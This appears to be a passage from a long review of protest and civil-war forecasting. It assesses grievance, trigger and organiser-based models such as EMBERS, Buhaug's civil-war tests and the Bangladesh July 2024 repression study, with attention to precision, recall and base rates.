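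The volume of news also changes for reasons unrelated to discontent. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The shape of things to come?*, found that the number of domestic events in ICEWS rose steeply from 1996, although many scholars think violent conflict was declining. They suggest that growing news coverage may explain the rise. A model that treated every increase as rising discontent would raise its forecasts year after year.

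Text also reflects both anger and publicity. The word "racismo" may have become more common in Brazilian news before the 2014 protest because resentment was growing or because articles were covering the planned protest. The cause does not matter for a data-driven forecast, but it does for a test of grievance theory, because publicity would predict the protest even if resentment had not changed in years.

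### Four theories of nonviolent uprisings

Chenoweth and Ulfelder compared grievance directly with other explanations of protest. They tested four kinds of theory on the onset of major nonviolent uprisings:

- Grievance theories hold that people rise up because of deprivation or unjust treatment.
- Modernisation theory holds that economic development creates educated, urban citizens who demand a say in government.
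- Resource mobilisation theory holds that people rise up when they have the organisations, money and contacts to do so.
- Political opportunity theories hold that people rise up when a government looks open to pressure, or too weak or divided to resist it.

Chenoweth and Ulfelder chose a short list of variables for each theory, built a model from each list and scored the models on cases they had held back. They used AUC and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes. When an uprising occurs, a model that gave it a 10% chance scores −2.3, and one that gave it a 1% chance scores −4.6.

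The political opportunity model, which used data on how vulnerable or open a government was, best predicted where uprisings would start, both in the cases used to build the models and in the others. The grievance and resource mobilisation models also had some predictive value.

Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four models and forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that uprisings may depend less on a country's structural conditions than on the decisions of the people involved. In the view of Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari, the political opportunity model was better than the other three, but all four models and the combined one performed poorly.

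The forecast years were unusually difficult. The Arab Spring surprised governments and academics in 2011, and a model that failed that year might do better in a quieter one. But Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found a decline in accuracy that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain. They re-examined a well-known model of political instability that had been highly accurate when Goldstone and colleagues published it in 2010. Its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor in later years. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with Chenoweth and Ulfelder's forecasts of nonviolent uprisings.

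They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and that researchers should be careful about treating a good or bad forecast as evidence for or against a theory. The same caution applies to the ranking of the four theories. Political opportunity did best over the years Chenoweth and Ulfelder tested, but the order might differ in another period.

The comparison is also a limited test of Gurr's idea because it relied largely on structural conditions, which stand in for grievances without measuring what people felt. Most of these conditions change too slowly to show when a grievance is building.

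### Forecasts of civil war

Researchers have tested grievance measures more thoroughly on civil war than on protest. The results don't transfer directly, since wars are rarer and need weapons and an armed organisation, but the tests show what better measurement can add.

Buhaug and colleagues counted as a civil war any conflict between a government and rebels that killed at least 25 people in battle within a year, which gave 183 onsets between 1960 and 2005. Countries were at higher risk if they had a very poor ethnic group or discriminated against a large one. Income inequality between individuals had no clear effect on civil wars in general. The result for poor groups shrank considerably without the most unequal cases (Argentina, Russia and Thailand in some years).

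Discrimination had its largest effect on ethnic wars for control of the government. Buhaug and colleagues estimated that a typical country's annual risk of such a war more than quadruples, from under 0.3% to 1.3%, when discrimination rises from very little to a great deal. That is a strong effect for explaining war, but a forecaster would still expect no such war in about 99 years out of 100 in the country with more discrimination.

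Buhaug and colleagues also ran an out-of-sample test. Using data from 1960 to 1999, they built one model with the usual measures of inequality between individuals and another with their measures of inequality between groups. They converted each country's estimated risk for 1999, p, into a risk for the next ten years with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a yearly risk of 5% becomes 40% over a decade. They predicted civil war in every country with a ten-year risk of at least 50%. Civil wars broke out in 26 of the 130 countries between 2000 and 2009.

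| Civil-war model | Countries warned of | Correct warnings | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individuals | 14 | 4 | 29% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Inequality between groups | 17 | 8 | 47% | 31% | 0.76 |

The article gives the second model's recall as 44%, but that figure divides the model's 8 correct warnings by the 18 outbreaks it missed. Dividing by all 26 outbreaks gives 31%.

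The group measures doubled the number of correct warnings and reduced false alarms from ten to nine. Theory clearly helped here, because it gave Buhaug and colleagues a reason to look at groups before they looked at the forecasts. But the gain is four countries, and the difference in AUC is small. Among countries with no new war, Ethiopia had the highest estimated risk, at 77%. Among those with an onset, the United States had the lowest, at 17%. It counts as an onset because the dataset treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a civil war.

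The test also compared two models that measured grievance in different ways. Both included population, income per person, democracy and whether the country was already at war. Because both models included grievance, comparing their scores does not measure how much a model gains from having any measure of it.

Chiba and Gleditsch rebuilt the model with monthly data. For civil wars of all kinds from 1996 to 2012, adding the group measures to a model that already had the individual measures brought no improvement. With a warning for every month in which the estimated risk was above 1%, the larger model caught 64 of 125 onsets and the smaller one caught 65. The group measures helped more when Chiba and Gleditsch looked separately at wars over territory, such as separatist rebellions, where the number of onsets caught rose from 38 to 41 out of 74. For wars over control of the government, it rose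 from 25 to 26 out of 73. Chiba and Gleditsch tested the models on the same data they used to build them, so these scores probably favor the larger models.

They mainly wanted to add a measure that changes quickly, because most grievance measures barely change from year to year. They used monthly ICEWS counts of events between governments and their opponents, separating words from actions, cooperation from conflict, and acts by governments from acts against them. They built the models on data from 1996–2012 and used counts of physical conflict, such as attacks, to forecast civil war onsets in 2013 and 2014.

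| AUC for civil-war onsets, 2013–14 | Grievance model | Grievance model plus events | Events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars over territory | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| Wars over government | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.592 |

Event data improved the forecasts for territorial wars and slightly worsened the ranking for wars over government. When Chiba and Gleditsch instead split the earlier data at random and predicted one part from the rest, events made almost no difference for territorial wars (0.864 against 0.865) but helped with wars over government (0.819 against 0.863). They describe the contribution of events as modest and inconsistent.

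The events-only model did much worse in every test of onset. Chiba and Gleditsch argue that without information on grievances, a model cannot distinguish an unorganised riot from the beginnings of a rebellion. For example, the events-only model rated Australia as a relatively high risk for civil war because of the 2005 Cronulla riots, in which surfers and young people of Middle Eastern origin clashed in a Sydney suburb. The argument is sensible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the events-only model also lacked population, income and the time since the country's last war, which a base-rate model would use. Any of these could account for much of the gap.

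Despite the high AUC scores, the predicted probabilities are low. In Chiba and Gleditsch's forecast for 2015, the highest risk of a new war over government was 10%, in the Central African Republic, and the highest for a new war over territory was 7%, in Indonesia. Telling riots and rebellions apart would also help a protest forecaster less than a civil war forecaster, because small, loosely organised outbreaks make up much of what a protest forecast has to cover.

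### Has anyone forecast from the build-up?

Gurr's theory is about the widening of a gap, but most of these measures record only its size. Buhaug and colleagues did include one measure of change, whether any ethnic group had lost political power in the preceding year. In their data for 1960–2005, such a loss more than doubled the odds of civil war. The effect was weaker and uncertain when they counted only major wars. In Chiba and Gleditsch's monthly data, the estimate was slightly negative and too imprecise to draw conclusions from.

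This measure could hardly have improved the forecast for 2000–2009, because the forecast projected each country's 1999 risk over the whole decade. A group's loss of power in 2004 had no effect on the forecast, while a loss just before 1999 raised the predicted risk for all ten years.

To test the build-up properly, a researcher would need repeated measurements of the same grievance. One model would use its current level, another would add how much it had risen over recent weeks or months, and the researcher would score both on how well they forecast later protests. Neither Buhaug and colleagues nor Chiba and Gleditsch made that comparison, and published protest forecasts that include it are hard to find. Surveys are too infrequent for this test and inequality data change too slowly, so prices and text are the most practical sources.

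Farming is an unusually clear case of hardship that builds up on a schedule. In allAfrica's *We Tracked 20 Years of Crop Cycles and Protests in Kenya* (2026), the economist Nicole Robiro describes a study with Sophia Seelos that tested whether protests follow the crop cycle. Farming families have food and money after a harvest. As these run out, the families enter the lean season, which lasts until the next harvest. If hardship drives protest, protests should be more common late in this cycle.

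Free time could produce a similar pattern, because farmers who protest during the harvest lose income and may wait until there is less to do in the fields. To separate the two explanations, Robiro and Seelos used data on the greenness of plants to work out when crops were harvested in each ward, Kenya's smallest administrative unit, and combined this with ACLED's records from 2000 to 2019. They needed local dates because growing conditions vary widely across Kenya. Their analysis accounted for lasting differences between places and for shocks that affected the whole country, and excluded waves of protest over elections.

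Protests in farming areas rose two to three months after the harvest and were most frequent around sowing time. The low level around the harvest fits both hardship and free time as explanations, because people are then relatively well off and busy. The peak around sowing fits hardship somewhat better, because farmers cannot easily postpone sowing either, though they may still have more free time then than at harvest.

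Robiro suggests that early warning systems could add local crop calendars at little cost. One could test whether this would improve forecasts by fitting a model to data up to 2015, with and without the calendar, and scoring both versions on 2016 to 2019. The baseline should be a model that uses the typical number of protests in each ward in each month. It would capture the effect of an ordinary farming season from past protests without any theory of hunger, much as the Bolivian system uses the seasonal pattern of roadblocks. The calendar would add information when late rains delayed the harvest and shifted the lean months.

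Even then, the gain would apply to only a small part of Kenya's unrest. By Robiro's count, about 7% of the country's protests over two decades concerned farming, and these were separate from demonstrations over food prices, taxes and elections. The timing of the protests against the fuel price rise of May 2026 depended on a government decision rather than a harvest.

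## Can a trigger event be recognised before protest follows?

Kenya's farmers know roughly when the lean months will come, but people outside the government may get no warning of a fuel price rise. Muthiah and colleagues sort civil unrest by whether a forecaster can know its cause and its timing in advance:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
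| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | Black swan events |

Planned events, such as the marches that parties and unions call, are usually the largest, and EMBERS could forecast them from the organisers' announcements. Recurring events follow a routine. In Argentina and Chile, mothers of people who disappeared under the military dictatorships protest in the same square on a fixed day of the week. The cause of these protests is known, but a forecaster doesn't need it because the day never changes. Black swan events are rare and surprise almost everyone, as the rapid rise of Islamic State did.

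A theory of triggers would have to forecast spontaneous protests. A fare increase of less than 7%, from 3 reais to 3.20, set off Brazil's 2013 protests, and demonstrators were soon also protesting against corruption, overspending and police brutality. A forecaster therefore has to know about the underlying tensions and distinguish events that trigger protests from events that don't. Muthiah and colleagues raised this problem but left it to future research.

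One way around the problem is to wait for people to react. In Venezuela, protests began in January 2014 after the murder of a former Miss Venezuela, and grew after an attempted rape of a student on a campus in San Cristóbal. EMBERS picked up some of the first calls to protest in and around the city, and correctly forecast that students would take part and that the protests would turn violent. This warning was useful but depended on the response to the crime. Recognising the trigger from the event itself would have given forecasters more time.

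### What a list of triggers leaves out

The triggers listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* seem to have little in common. They include a truck bombing in Afghanistan, a year-long ban on TikTok in Albania and the murder of a fourteen-year-old girl in Argentina. Some are conditions rather than events, such as the rising costs and poverty listed for one Albanian protest in 2022. Others happened long before the protest. Argentina's government introduced a bill on private property in March 2026, and thousands of people protested against it in the streets in August.

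The tracker includes only events that triggered protest, so it can't show which events will become triggers. For example, it leaves out a ban that people grumbled about and then accepted.

Suppose a tracker lists 40 protest waves in 20 countries over ten years, and fuel price rises set off 12 of them. A forecaster who had warned of protest after every price rise would have caught 12 of the 40 waves, a recall of 30%. Calculating precision, the share of warnings that were correct, also requires knowing how many price rises were not followed by a protest wave. Precision would be 80% if there were 15 price rises in all, but only 4% if there were 300.

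Even a 4% risk would be about 14 times the usual weekly risk if the other 28 waves all began in the roughly 10,100 weeks without a price rise, counted across the 20 countries. But most warnings can still be wrong when the risk is much higher than usual, as with the unrest events in the IMF's index.

Without the failed sparks, the forecaster also can't learn which price rises are the dangerous ones. Suppose that 9 of the 12 successful sparks were increases of more than 20%. It would be natural to conclude that large increases are riskier, but that depends on how many of the 300 price rises were large:

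| Price rises in ten years | Number | Followed by a wave | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| If most were large: above 20% | 225 | 9 | 4% |
| If most were large: 20% or less | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| If few were large: above 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| If few were large: 20% or less | 270 | 3 | 1% |

The size of an increase is very useful for forecasting if few increases were large and useless if most were, but the tracker would look the same in both cases.

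### Police killings with and without a reaction

Police killings in the United States are one of the few kinds of potential trigger for which researchers have a nearly complete count. The *Washington Post* has recorded every fatal police shooting it could find since the start of 2015, whether or not anyone protested.

Waldherr, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Waves of Attention to Racial Injustice on Social Media*, used this list to ask why some killings become focusing events, events that draw public attention to a wider problem. Scholars disagree about whether anyone can identify focusing events in advance. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thinks so, and looks for events that are rare, sudden and harmful, and that the public and political leaders learn about at the same time. Others argue that almost any event could become one, depending on how people describe it afterwards.

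Waldherr and colleagues examined all 1,952 killings on the list from 1 January 2015 to 8 December 2016. They built likely hashtags from each victim's name, such as "JusticeFor" followed by the name, and searched for them in a 10% sample of all tweets from the two weeks after the death. They found no matching tweet for 59.3% of the killings. Only 1.9%, or about 37, drew more than the average number of tweets.

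They then estimated how features of each killing affected the odds of at least one tweet, holding the other features constant:

| Feature of the killing | Compared with | Odds of at least one tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Victim under 18 | 65 or over | 7.0 times as high |
| Black victim | White victim | 2.7 times |
| No clear evidence on whether the victim attacked | Victim attacked | 2.1 times |
| Female victim | Male victim | 2.0 times |
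| Officer wore a body camera | No body camera | 1.4 times |
| Victim had a gun | Unarmed or unclear | 0.59 times |
| Victim had a knife or blunt weapon | Unarmed or unclear | 0.54 times |

Odds 2.7 times as high would raise a 30% chance to about 54%. These differences are sizeable, and a forecaster could know most of the features within hours or days of a death.

But one tweet is a low threshold, and some features that got a victim noticed did not make the reaction larger. Black victims and those who posed no clear threat to the police still drew more tweets, but age no longer mattered consistently. Women were more likely than men to get a hashtag, yet the waves of tweets about them were smaller. Waves were larger when news organisations or accounts with many followers tweeted early, and largest in places with about a million people.

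The evidence therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about focusing events. Some of the variables associated with large waves are hard to use in forecasting because they become known only once a wave has started. Waldherr and colleagues also fitted their models to these killings without testing the models on later killings.

Research on street protest finds some of the same patterns as research on tweets, although the two measure different behaviour. *Which Lives Matter?* (Burch, 2023) found that race was the most important factor. Black victims were more likely than others to trend on Google and to be the subject of protests. Political mobilisation was also greater where there were more social justice organisations.

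The political scientist Shea Streeter has compiled data on police killings in 2015 and 2016 and any protests that followed. According to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, half of the people police kill each year are white, yet protests over their deaths are rare. Differences in the circumstances of the killings don't seem to explain this. In a 2019 dissertation, *The racial politics of police violence in the United States*, Streeter applied machine learning to more than 120 details of each killing, including the setting, the threat and what the police did. These details did not predict the victim's race. A forecaster who studied only what happened during a killing would therefore miss much of what makes protest likely.

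The typical police killing does not seem to trigger protest. In *Officer-Involved Killings and the Repression of Protest*, Burch used a national survey to compare people who had a police killing in their community shortly before they answered with people who had one afterwards. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference in how many had protested would suggest that the killing had an effect. For most people there was no difference. Among young Black respondents, those who had already had a killing nearby were 8.1 percentage points less likely to have protested, perhaps because it made protest look dangerous or futile. This effect disappeared when the victim was Black and posed little threat. In Burch's view, the thousands of protests over police killings concern only a handful of victims.

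### Do triggers matter if the build-up is well measured?

A forecaster might not need to recognise triggers if it were possible to recognise when a country is ready for one. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari make this argument by dividing the causes of major conflict into three layers:

- Structural risk factors are structural conditions, such as a country's level of economic development, that set its underlying level of risk.
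- Political precipitants are patterns of behaviour that regularly raise the risk over the medium term, such as a run of labour protests against rising prices.
- Triggering actions are the specific events that start the conflict, such as the self-immolation of Mohamed Bouazizi in Tunisia in December 2010.

Structural factors are the easiest to observe. Precipitants are becoming easier to observe because event data record many of the smaller incidents that make them up. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari consider triggers difficult or even impossible to observe consistently across countries, because an act that matters in one country may mean nothing in another. They expect this problem to matter less as researchers measure precipitants better, since a trigger can start a major conflict only where precipitants have already brought the country to a critical point.

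If potential triggers are common, a forecaster who knew how tense each country was could forecast uprisings well by country and year without knowing anything about the triggers. Suppose that a tense country and a calm one each have 40 potential triggers a year, such as police killings or price rises. If each has a 5% chance of starting an uprising in the tense country, the chance of at least one uprising in the year is 87% (1 − 0.95^40). If each has a 0.1% chance in the calm country, the figure is about 4%. But even in the tense country, any particular police killing would probably not start an uprising. Better data on precipitants would improve forecasts by country and year much more than forecasts about particular events.

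The Arab uprisings test the argument at a suitable scale. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari trained their model on structural factors and yearly ICEWS counts of political events up to 2008, then used it to forecast major unarmed uprisings in 2011. It gave Egypt a 50.7% chance and Morocco a 97.5% chance, and both had one. But it gave Tunisia 0.3%, Bahrain 0.2%, Jordan 0.1% and Syria practically zero, and they had uprisings too. If Tunisia was at a critical point when Bouazizi died, the measured precipitants did not show it.

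This doesn't refute the argument, because yearly counts are a crude measure. They don't distinguish a burst of strikes in January from one in December, and a high count may only mean that a conflict has already begun. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge both problems. Still, one can explain away almost any missed uprising by saying that better data would have shown the build-up. The argument would be more convincing if monthly or weekly data showed a high risk in a country like Tunisia before the trigger.

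### Triggers with a date

Some triggers fall on dates known years in advance. In Argentina alone, the Carnegie Endowment lists protests on International Women's Day in 2025 and on the anniversary of the 1976 coup in 2024. In June 2026 the eleventh annual Ni Una Menos ("Not One Less") march against the killing of women also followed the murder of a fourteen-year-old girl. A base-rate model that looks back only three months, like the one EMBERS used, would miss these annual protests because its data wouldn't include the previous year's.

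EMBERS made some use of the calendar. Its alert for Caracas on 18 February 2014 included a note that the date fell in the seventh week of the year, which had averaged about 57 events, compared with 22 in a typical week. This difference is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern, because a comparison of all 52 weeks would turn up one this unusual about one time in five even if protest had no such pattern.

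Large public events can also give people an occasion to protest. In June 2013 Brazil hosted the Confederations Cup, a football tournament, and most of the protests took place in the host cities. Muthiah and colleagues believe that the international media coverage helped the protests gain momentum. EMBERS sent most of its alerts for those cities. The match schedule was public, but in May it would not have been much help to a forecaster who didn't know that so many Brazilians were about to protest.

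An election helps a forecaster identify a period to watch more than an exact day, because the trigger can come before or after the vote. In Algeria in February 2019, the trigger was the president's decision to seek a fifth term. In Afghanistan that November, it was a delay in announcing the final count from September's vote, and in Angola in 2022, it was a court's rejection of the runner-up's complaint. Price reforms have dates too, but a government that expects protest has a reason to announce them at short notice. When Angola cut fuel subsidies in June 2023, the price of fuel nearly doubled and protests followed.

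Knowing the date is not enough to predict whether people will protest, or how many will. According to Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari, organisers planned the first protests of Egypt's 2011 uprising only as demonstrations against police brutality, and the response surprised them.

A big advantage of scheduled triggers is that researchers can easily count the ones that don't lead to protest. A researcher can list every election, anniversary and announced price reform over ten years, record which ones led to protest, and test whether adding the list improves a base-rate model on later years. This would take little work compared with monitoring social media, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

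### Learning the warning signs from news

Other triggers are not scheduled, so forecasters have tried to find them in text. In *Analyzing Civil Unrest through Social Media* (Hua, Lu and colleagues, 2013), members of the EMBERS team reported that Twitter data can give new insights into the causes of unrest, including trigger events. But a trigger is easier to find after a protest, when the researcher knows where and when to look.

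*Modeling Precursors for Event Forecasting via Nested Multi-Instance Learning* (Ning, Muthiah and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that forecasts a protest in a city at least a day ahead and picks out the news articles that pointed to it, which the researchers call precursors. They used data from 6,000 news outlets that they tracked in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between July 2012 and December 2014. Nobody has to label individual articles as warning signs, because the method learns which articles matter using only whether a protest followed each run of several days of news.

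It does this in three steps. It first turns each article into a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning, and gives it a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here w is a set of weights, the same for every article, so articles with similar content get similar probabilities. The model averages the probabilities of all the articles published on a day to get a daily probability, then averages the daily probabilities to get the forecast. Training adjusts the weights until the forecasts fit what happened. Any article whose probability is above a set level counts as a precursor.

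This avoids the main weakness of a list of triggers, because the training data include days that no protest followed. If protest rarely followed articles about price rises, the weights would reflect that.

Averaging makes the method better suited to a gradual build-up than to a sudden event. Suppose a city has 100 articles a day for five days, and each has a probability of 0.2 except one on the last day, which reports a police killing and has a probability of 0.95. The last day's average rises only to 0.2075 and the forecast to 0.2015. If half of that day's articles covered the killing and had a probability of 0.95, the forecast would rise to 0.275. The killing therefore affects the forecast noticeably only once it is widely reported, and by then a reaction may have begun.

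The basic version of the method also penalises large day-to-day changes in probability, on the assumption that most protests develop over time. Ning and colleagues recognised that this handles sudden events poorly, so in a second version they reduced the penalty when one day's news differs greatly from the previous day's.

Their main example is a protest in Argentina by people demanding work. The leading precursor was an article about living standards and rising poverty. Others included reports of similar events in the previous ten days and an international court's ruling on Argentina's debt. Most of these look more like signs of a grievance, or of protest already in progress, than like triggers. As with the word "racismo" in Brazilian news, the method can't separate the causes of a protest from publicity for it. One could test whether it recognises triggers by removing every article that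 mentions a planned or past protest and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Repression as a trigger

Police violence against demonstrators is a promising trigger to study, because event data record it by day and place. Past research has found mixed effects. Siddiqui and Roy (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, cite a study of apartheid South Africa in which repression generally reduced protest, and one of the US civil rights movement in which it caused outrage and more protest. Among the German far right in the early 1990s, police intervention tended to escalate protests, while bans and trials reduced participation.

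The uprising that ended Sheikh Hasina's fifteen-year rule of Bangladesh began as student protests against a quota system for government jobs. On 14 July 2024 Hasina called the protesters children of wartime collaborators, an extreme insult in Bangladesh. Members of the ruling party's student wing attacked protesters the next day. On 16 July police shot dead Abu Sayeed, an unarmed 23-year-old student, and a video of the killing spread online. Protests broke out across the country, and Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August.

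Siddiqui and Roy used ACLED data to test whether killings led to more protest. They compared the number of protest events each day in each of the country's eight divisions with the number of deaths from political violence there the day before. They accounted for lasting differences between divisions and for anything that affected the whole country on a given day. They took the square root of both numbers to limit the influence of extreme days.

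Siddiqui and Roy found no clear effect of deaths on protest before 16 July (a coefficient of −0.07, which could easily be zero). From 16 July, the coefficient was 0.26. In a division that would otherwise have had four protest events the next day, nine deaths would raise the expected number to nearly eight. When they moved the dividing line to 19 July, the deadliest day of that month, the change was smaller and less certain. They conclude that the killing of Abu Sayeed, and the video in particular, turned repression from an ineffective deterrent into a cause of protest.

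The change is plausible, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Siddiqui and Roy describe the killings around 16 July as the first wave of lethal violence, so there were probably few earlier deaths from which to estimate an effect. The insult, the attacks and the shooting also came within three days of each other, too close together for this test to separate their effects.

Another problem is that an event may be recognised as a trigger only in hindsight. Siddiqui and Roy warn against calling an event "transformative" only because of what came after it, and prefer the term "catalytic moral shock". But by their definition, an event is a moral shock only if the public recognises the government's actions as indefensible. On the morning of 16 July, a forecaster could have known that police were attacking students, but would still have had to predict how the public would react.

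Siddiqui and Roy also trained a machine-learning model, XGBoost, to forecast each day's number of protest events nationwide using only data from earlier days. Its out-of-sample R² was 0.646, meaning its squared errors were about 65% smaller than those from always forecasting the test days' average. Its typical error was about 14 events a day, compared with roughly 23 for that average. Recent use of excessive force against protesters was by far the most important predictor.

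That score is good for such a chaotic period, but several things make it look better than it is. Siddiqui and Roy chose how many days back the model should look by comparing out-of-sample scores, and a hand-picked set of variables raised R² from 0.606 to 0.646. One variable marked "major event" days, such as the day Abu Sayeed died, and they chose these days from an account written after the uprising had succeeded. They compared XGBoost with another machine-learning model but not with a forecast that tomorrow will be like today, which is hard to beat during a wave of protest. The leading predictor, excessive force against protesters, also partly measures how much protest there already was, because it can only occur when people are protesting.

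The model mainly forecasts the next day of a protest wave already under way. It could learn that violence by the authorities leads to more protest only from days when it had already done so, and by Siddiqui and Roy's own estimate there was no clear sign of that before 16 July. On 18 July it might have predicted that the next day would be worse, but on 13 July, the day before Hasina's remark, nothing in its data indicated that this crackdown would end differently from earlier ones.

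## Do opinion leaders and organisers make protest easier to forecast?

Triggers are hard to recognise in advance, but organisers usually tell protesters when and where to meet, and forecasters can read those announcements in newspapers or on Facebook. An opinion leader, such as a singer or a cleric, can make thousands of people angrier or bolder without naming a date, so forecasters have to infer that influence, usually from data on who follows and repeats whom. They have done much better with organisers than with opinion leaders. One person can play both roles, as Leopoldo López, a Venezuelan opposition politician, did in early 2014 when he was a leading critic of the government and also called people to marches.

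### How software reads a call to protest

Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, describe EMBERS's planned-protest model. Its design rests on the theory that organisers should announce most protests in advance, because large protests are more likely to succeed and publishing the time and place makes it easier to gather a large crowd. To check this, the team reviewed 288 protests. They found earlier announcements for 225 (78%), classed 49 as spontaneous and could not tell for the other 14.

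By these figures, even a perfect model that reads only announcements would catch about 80% of protests. The real limit is probably lower, because the reviewers knew which protest they were looking for, and some announcements may have come too late to be useful.

The model first finds messages that call for a protest. The team combined four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) with verbs such as "plan" and "announce", and translated them into Spanish and Portuguese. Software analysed the grammar of these phrases and looked for similar constructions in other sentences that mentioned both a protest and a future date. After an expert checked the results, the team had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. One rule matches forms of "plan" and "protest" with fewer than four words between them, so it catches "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow".

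Next the model works out the date. For a tweet from 10 June 2014 saying "we'll get together on Friday", it would give 13 June. It got just over 80% of dates right.

Places are harder to identify because a news article often mentions several. The model uses probabilistic soft logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. It combines two statements by adding their degrees and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0. For example, if "Washington" is certainly a place name (1.0) and refers to Washington, DC, to a degree of 0.6, the combined degree is 0.6. The two statements therefore support the conclusion that the article is about Washington, DC, to a degree of 0.6. If the model gave that conclusion only 0.1, it would incur a penalty for the shortfall of 0.5. Other evidence may favour Washington state, and the model looks for the answer with the smallest total penalty. Clues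 in the names of people and organisations, such as "mayor of Buenos Aires", count half as much as place names.

One Venezuelan article described a student march planned for Sunday and also mentioned several districts, a motorway and the mayor of a nearby town. The model gave Caracas, the correct location, a score of 0.42 and the two closest alternatives 0.26 each. It then issued a warning with the place and date.

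Muthiah and colleagues scored the model on ten Latin American countries in March 2014. They used EMBERS's stricter matching rule, with the 300 km limit:

| Source of announcements | Precision | Recall | Mean lead time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 69% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Twitter | 97% | 15% | 2.8 |
| Facebook | 74% | 3% | 2.4 |
| All three | 73% | 51% | 4.1 |

The recall figures for the three sources add up to 53%, close to the combined 51%, so the sources mostly caught different protests. If organisers announced 78% of protests that month too, the model caught roughly two-thirds of the announced ones, and more than half of the protests it missed had also been announced and could in principle have been found.

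Recall was 80% in Argentina and Chile but 27% in Mexico and 3% in El Salvador, though only 36% of the warnings for Argentina were correct. The model did much better on Venezuela's 2014 protests than on Brazil's protests of June 2013. The team attributes the difference to the number of spontaneous protests in Brazil.

### Posts about future dates

Announcements also help forecast major protests, which are rarer. In *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, Kallus (2014) used records of protests that the company Recorded Future had extracted from more than 300,000 web sources in seven languages. Each record included the dates of both the post and the protest, so a tweet on Wednesday about a march on Sunday counted towards Sunday. Kallus covered 18 countries, mostly in the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia, and counted a protest as significant if it drew nearly three times the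 country's usual news coverage. About 6% of three-day periods met this threshold.

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. Its inputs were recent coverage of protests, the amount of violent language in that coverage, and mentions of protests planned for the next three days. Kallus trained it on data up to 5 March 2013 and tested it on the next four months. It warned of 75.5% of the periods with a significant protest and correctly gave no warning for 69.3% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 72.4%. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today scored 60.4%, and guessing would score 50%.

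Balanced accuracy does not show what share of a model's alarms are false. If 6% of periods in the test months had a significant protest, the model would catch 45 of the 60 such periods in every 1,000 and raise about 290 false alarms, a precision of roughly 14%. The simple rule would catch 16 but raise only about 59 false alarms, a precision of 22%.

The best example in Kallus's paper is Egypt. From 6 June 2013 the model consistently forecast significant protests around 30 June, the first anniversary of Mohamed Morsi's presidency. Organisers had publicly chosen that date, and the US secretary of state, among others, commented on it beforehand. The model was less certain about 28 June, when smaller protests broke out spontaneously. Kallus calls tweets about future dates "particularly indicative", but the published scores are for the whole model, so they don't show how much these tweets added.

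### Reading notices or modelling leaders?

The planned-protest model does not require a theory of leadership. It records what a message announces, and treats a call from a national union the same as one from a student group with twenty members. A model of organisers would also use how often their past calls led to protests. Suppose nine of a union's last ten calls led to a protest, compared with two of the last ten from anonymous Facebook pages. A forecaster who knew this could give the next call from each source a very different probability.

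To use organisers in a forecast, software first has to identify who is calling the protest. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction in News Articles* (Shukla and Sanghvi, 2025) addresses this problem using 26,219 articles collected from Indian news sites between January and March 2017. Its software detected local words such as "bandh" (a general shutdown) and "dharna" (a sit-in), then tried to separate the people and organisations involved in a protest from others named in the same article. For example, if an article reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called a meeting about a protest, he should not be counted as a protester.

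Shukla and Sanghvi's filter for relevant articles had a precision of 85% and a recall of 69.5%. Their system was less accurate at extracting the people, organisations, dates and places involved, with a precision of 64.3% and a recall of 63%. They did not compare their forecasts with protests that later took place, so their results show that software can often find the organiser's name, but not that the name improves a forecast.

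Who calls a protest also matters for forecasting its size. An announcement usually gives the time and place, but organisers don't know how many people will come and have good reason to exaggerate. In February 2015, truckers in Colombia began a strike that lasted about a month and cost the economy around $300 million. According to Muthiah and colleagues, EMBERS detected the truckers' protests from the beginning but overestimated the number of events on two days.

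### A date without a leader

A protest can have a date before it has an organiser. By mid-September 2026 a TikTok user called V2 had posted a video proposing a protest in France on 17 October. The investigator Nico Dekens traces the call in *From TikTok to the Streets* (2026), drawing on reporting by *Le Monde* and the broadcaster TF1. V2 had no known connection to the Yellow Vests, the movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes. But AI-generated Yellow Vest posters and newly created or renamed accounts gave the impression that a national movement already existed. On 7 October Dekens judged that the date might bring separate protest groups together but that there was no coherent movement yet.

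Organisers became involved late in the 17 October protest. Two days beforehand, Carbonnet (2026) reported in *17 octobre*, for the television channel Public Sénat, that unions and parties were registering marches with the authorities and that estimates of the number of actions ranged from 250 to 1,000. On 16 October, RTL's *Mobilisation du 17 octobre* (2026) described a police intelligence note with a forecast of 60,000 to 110,000 demonstrators outside Paris.

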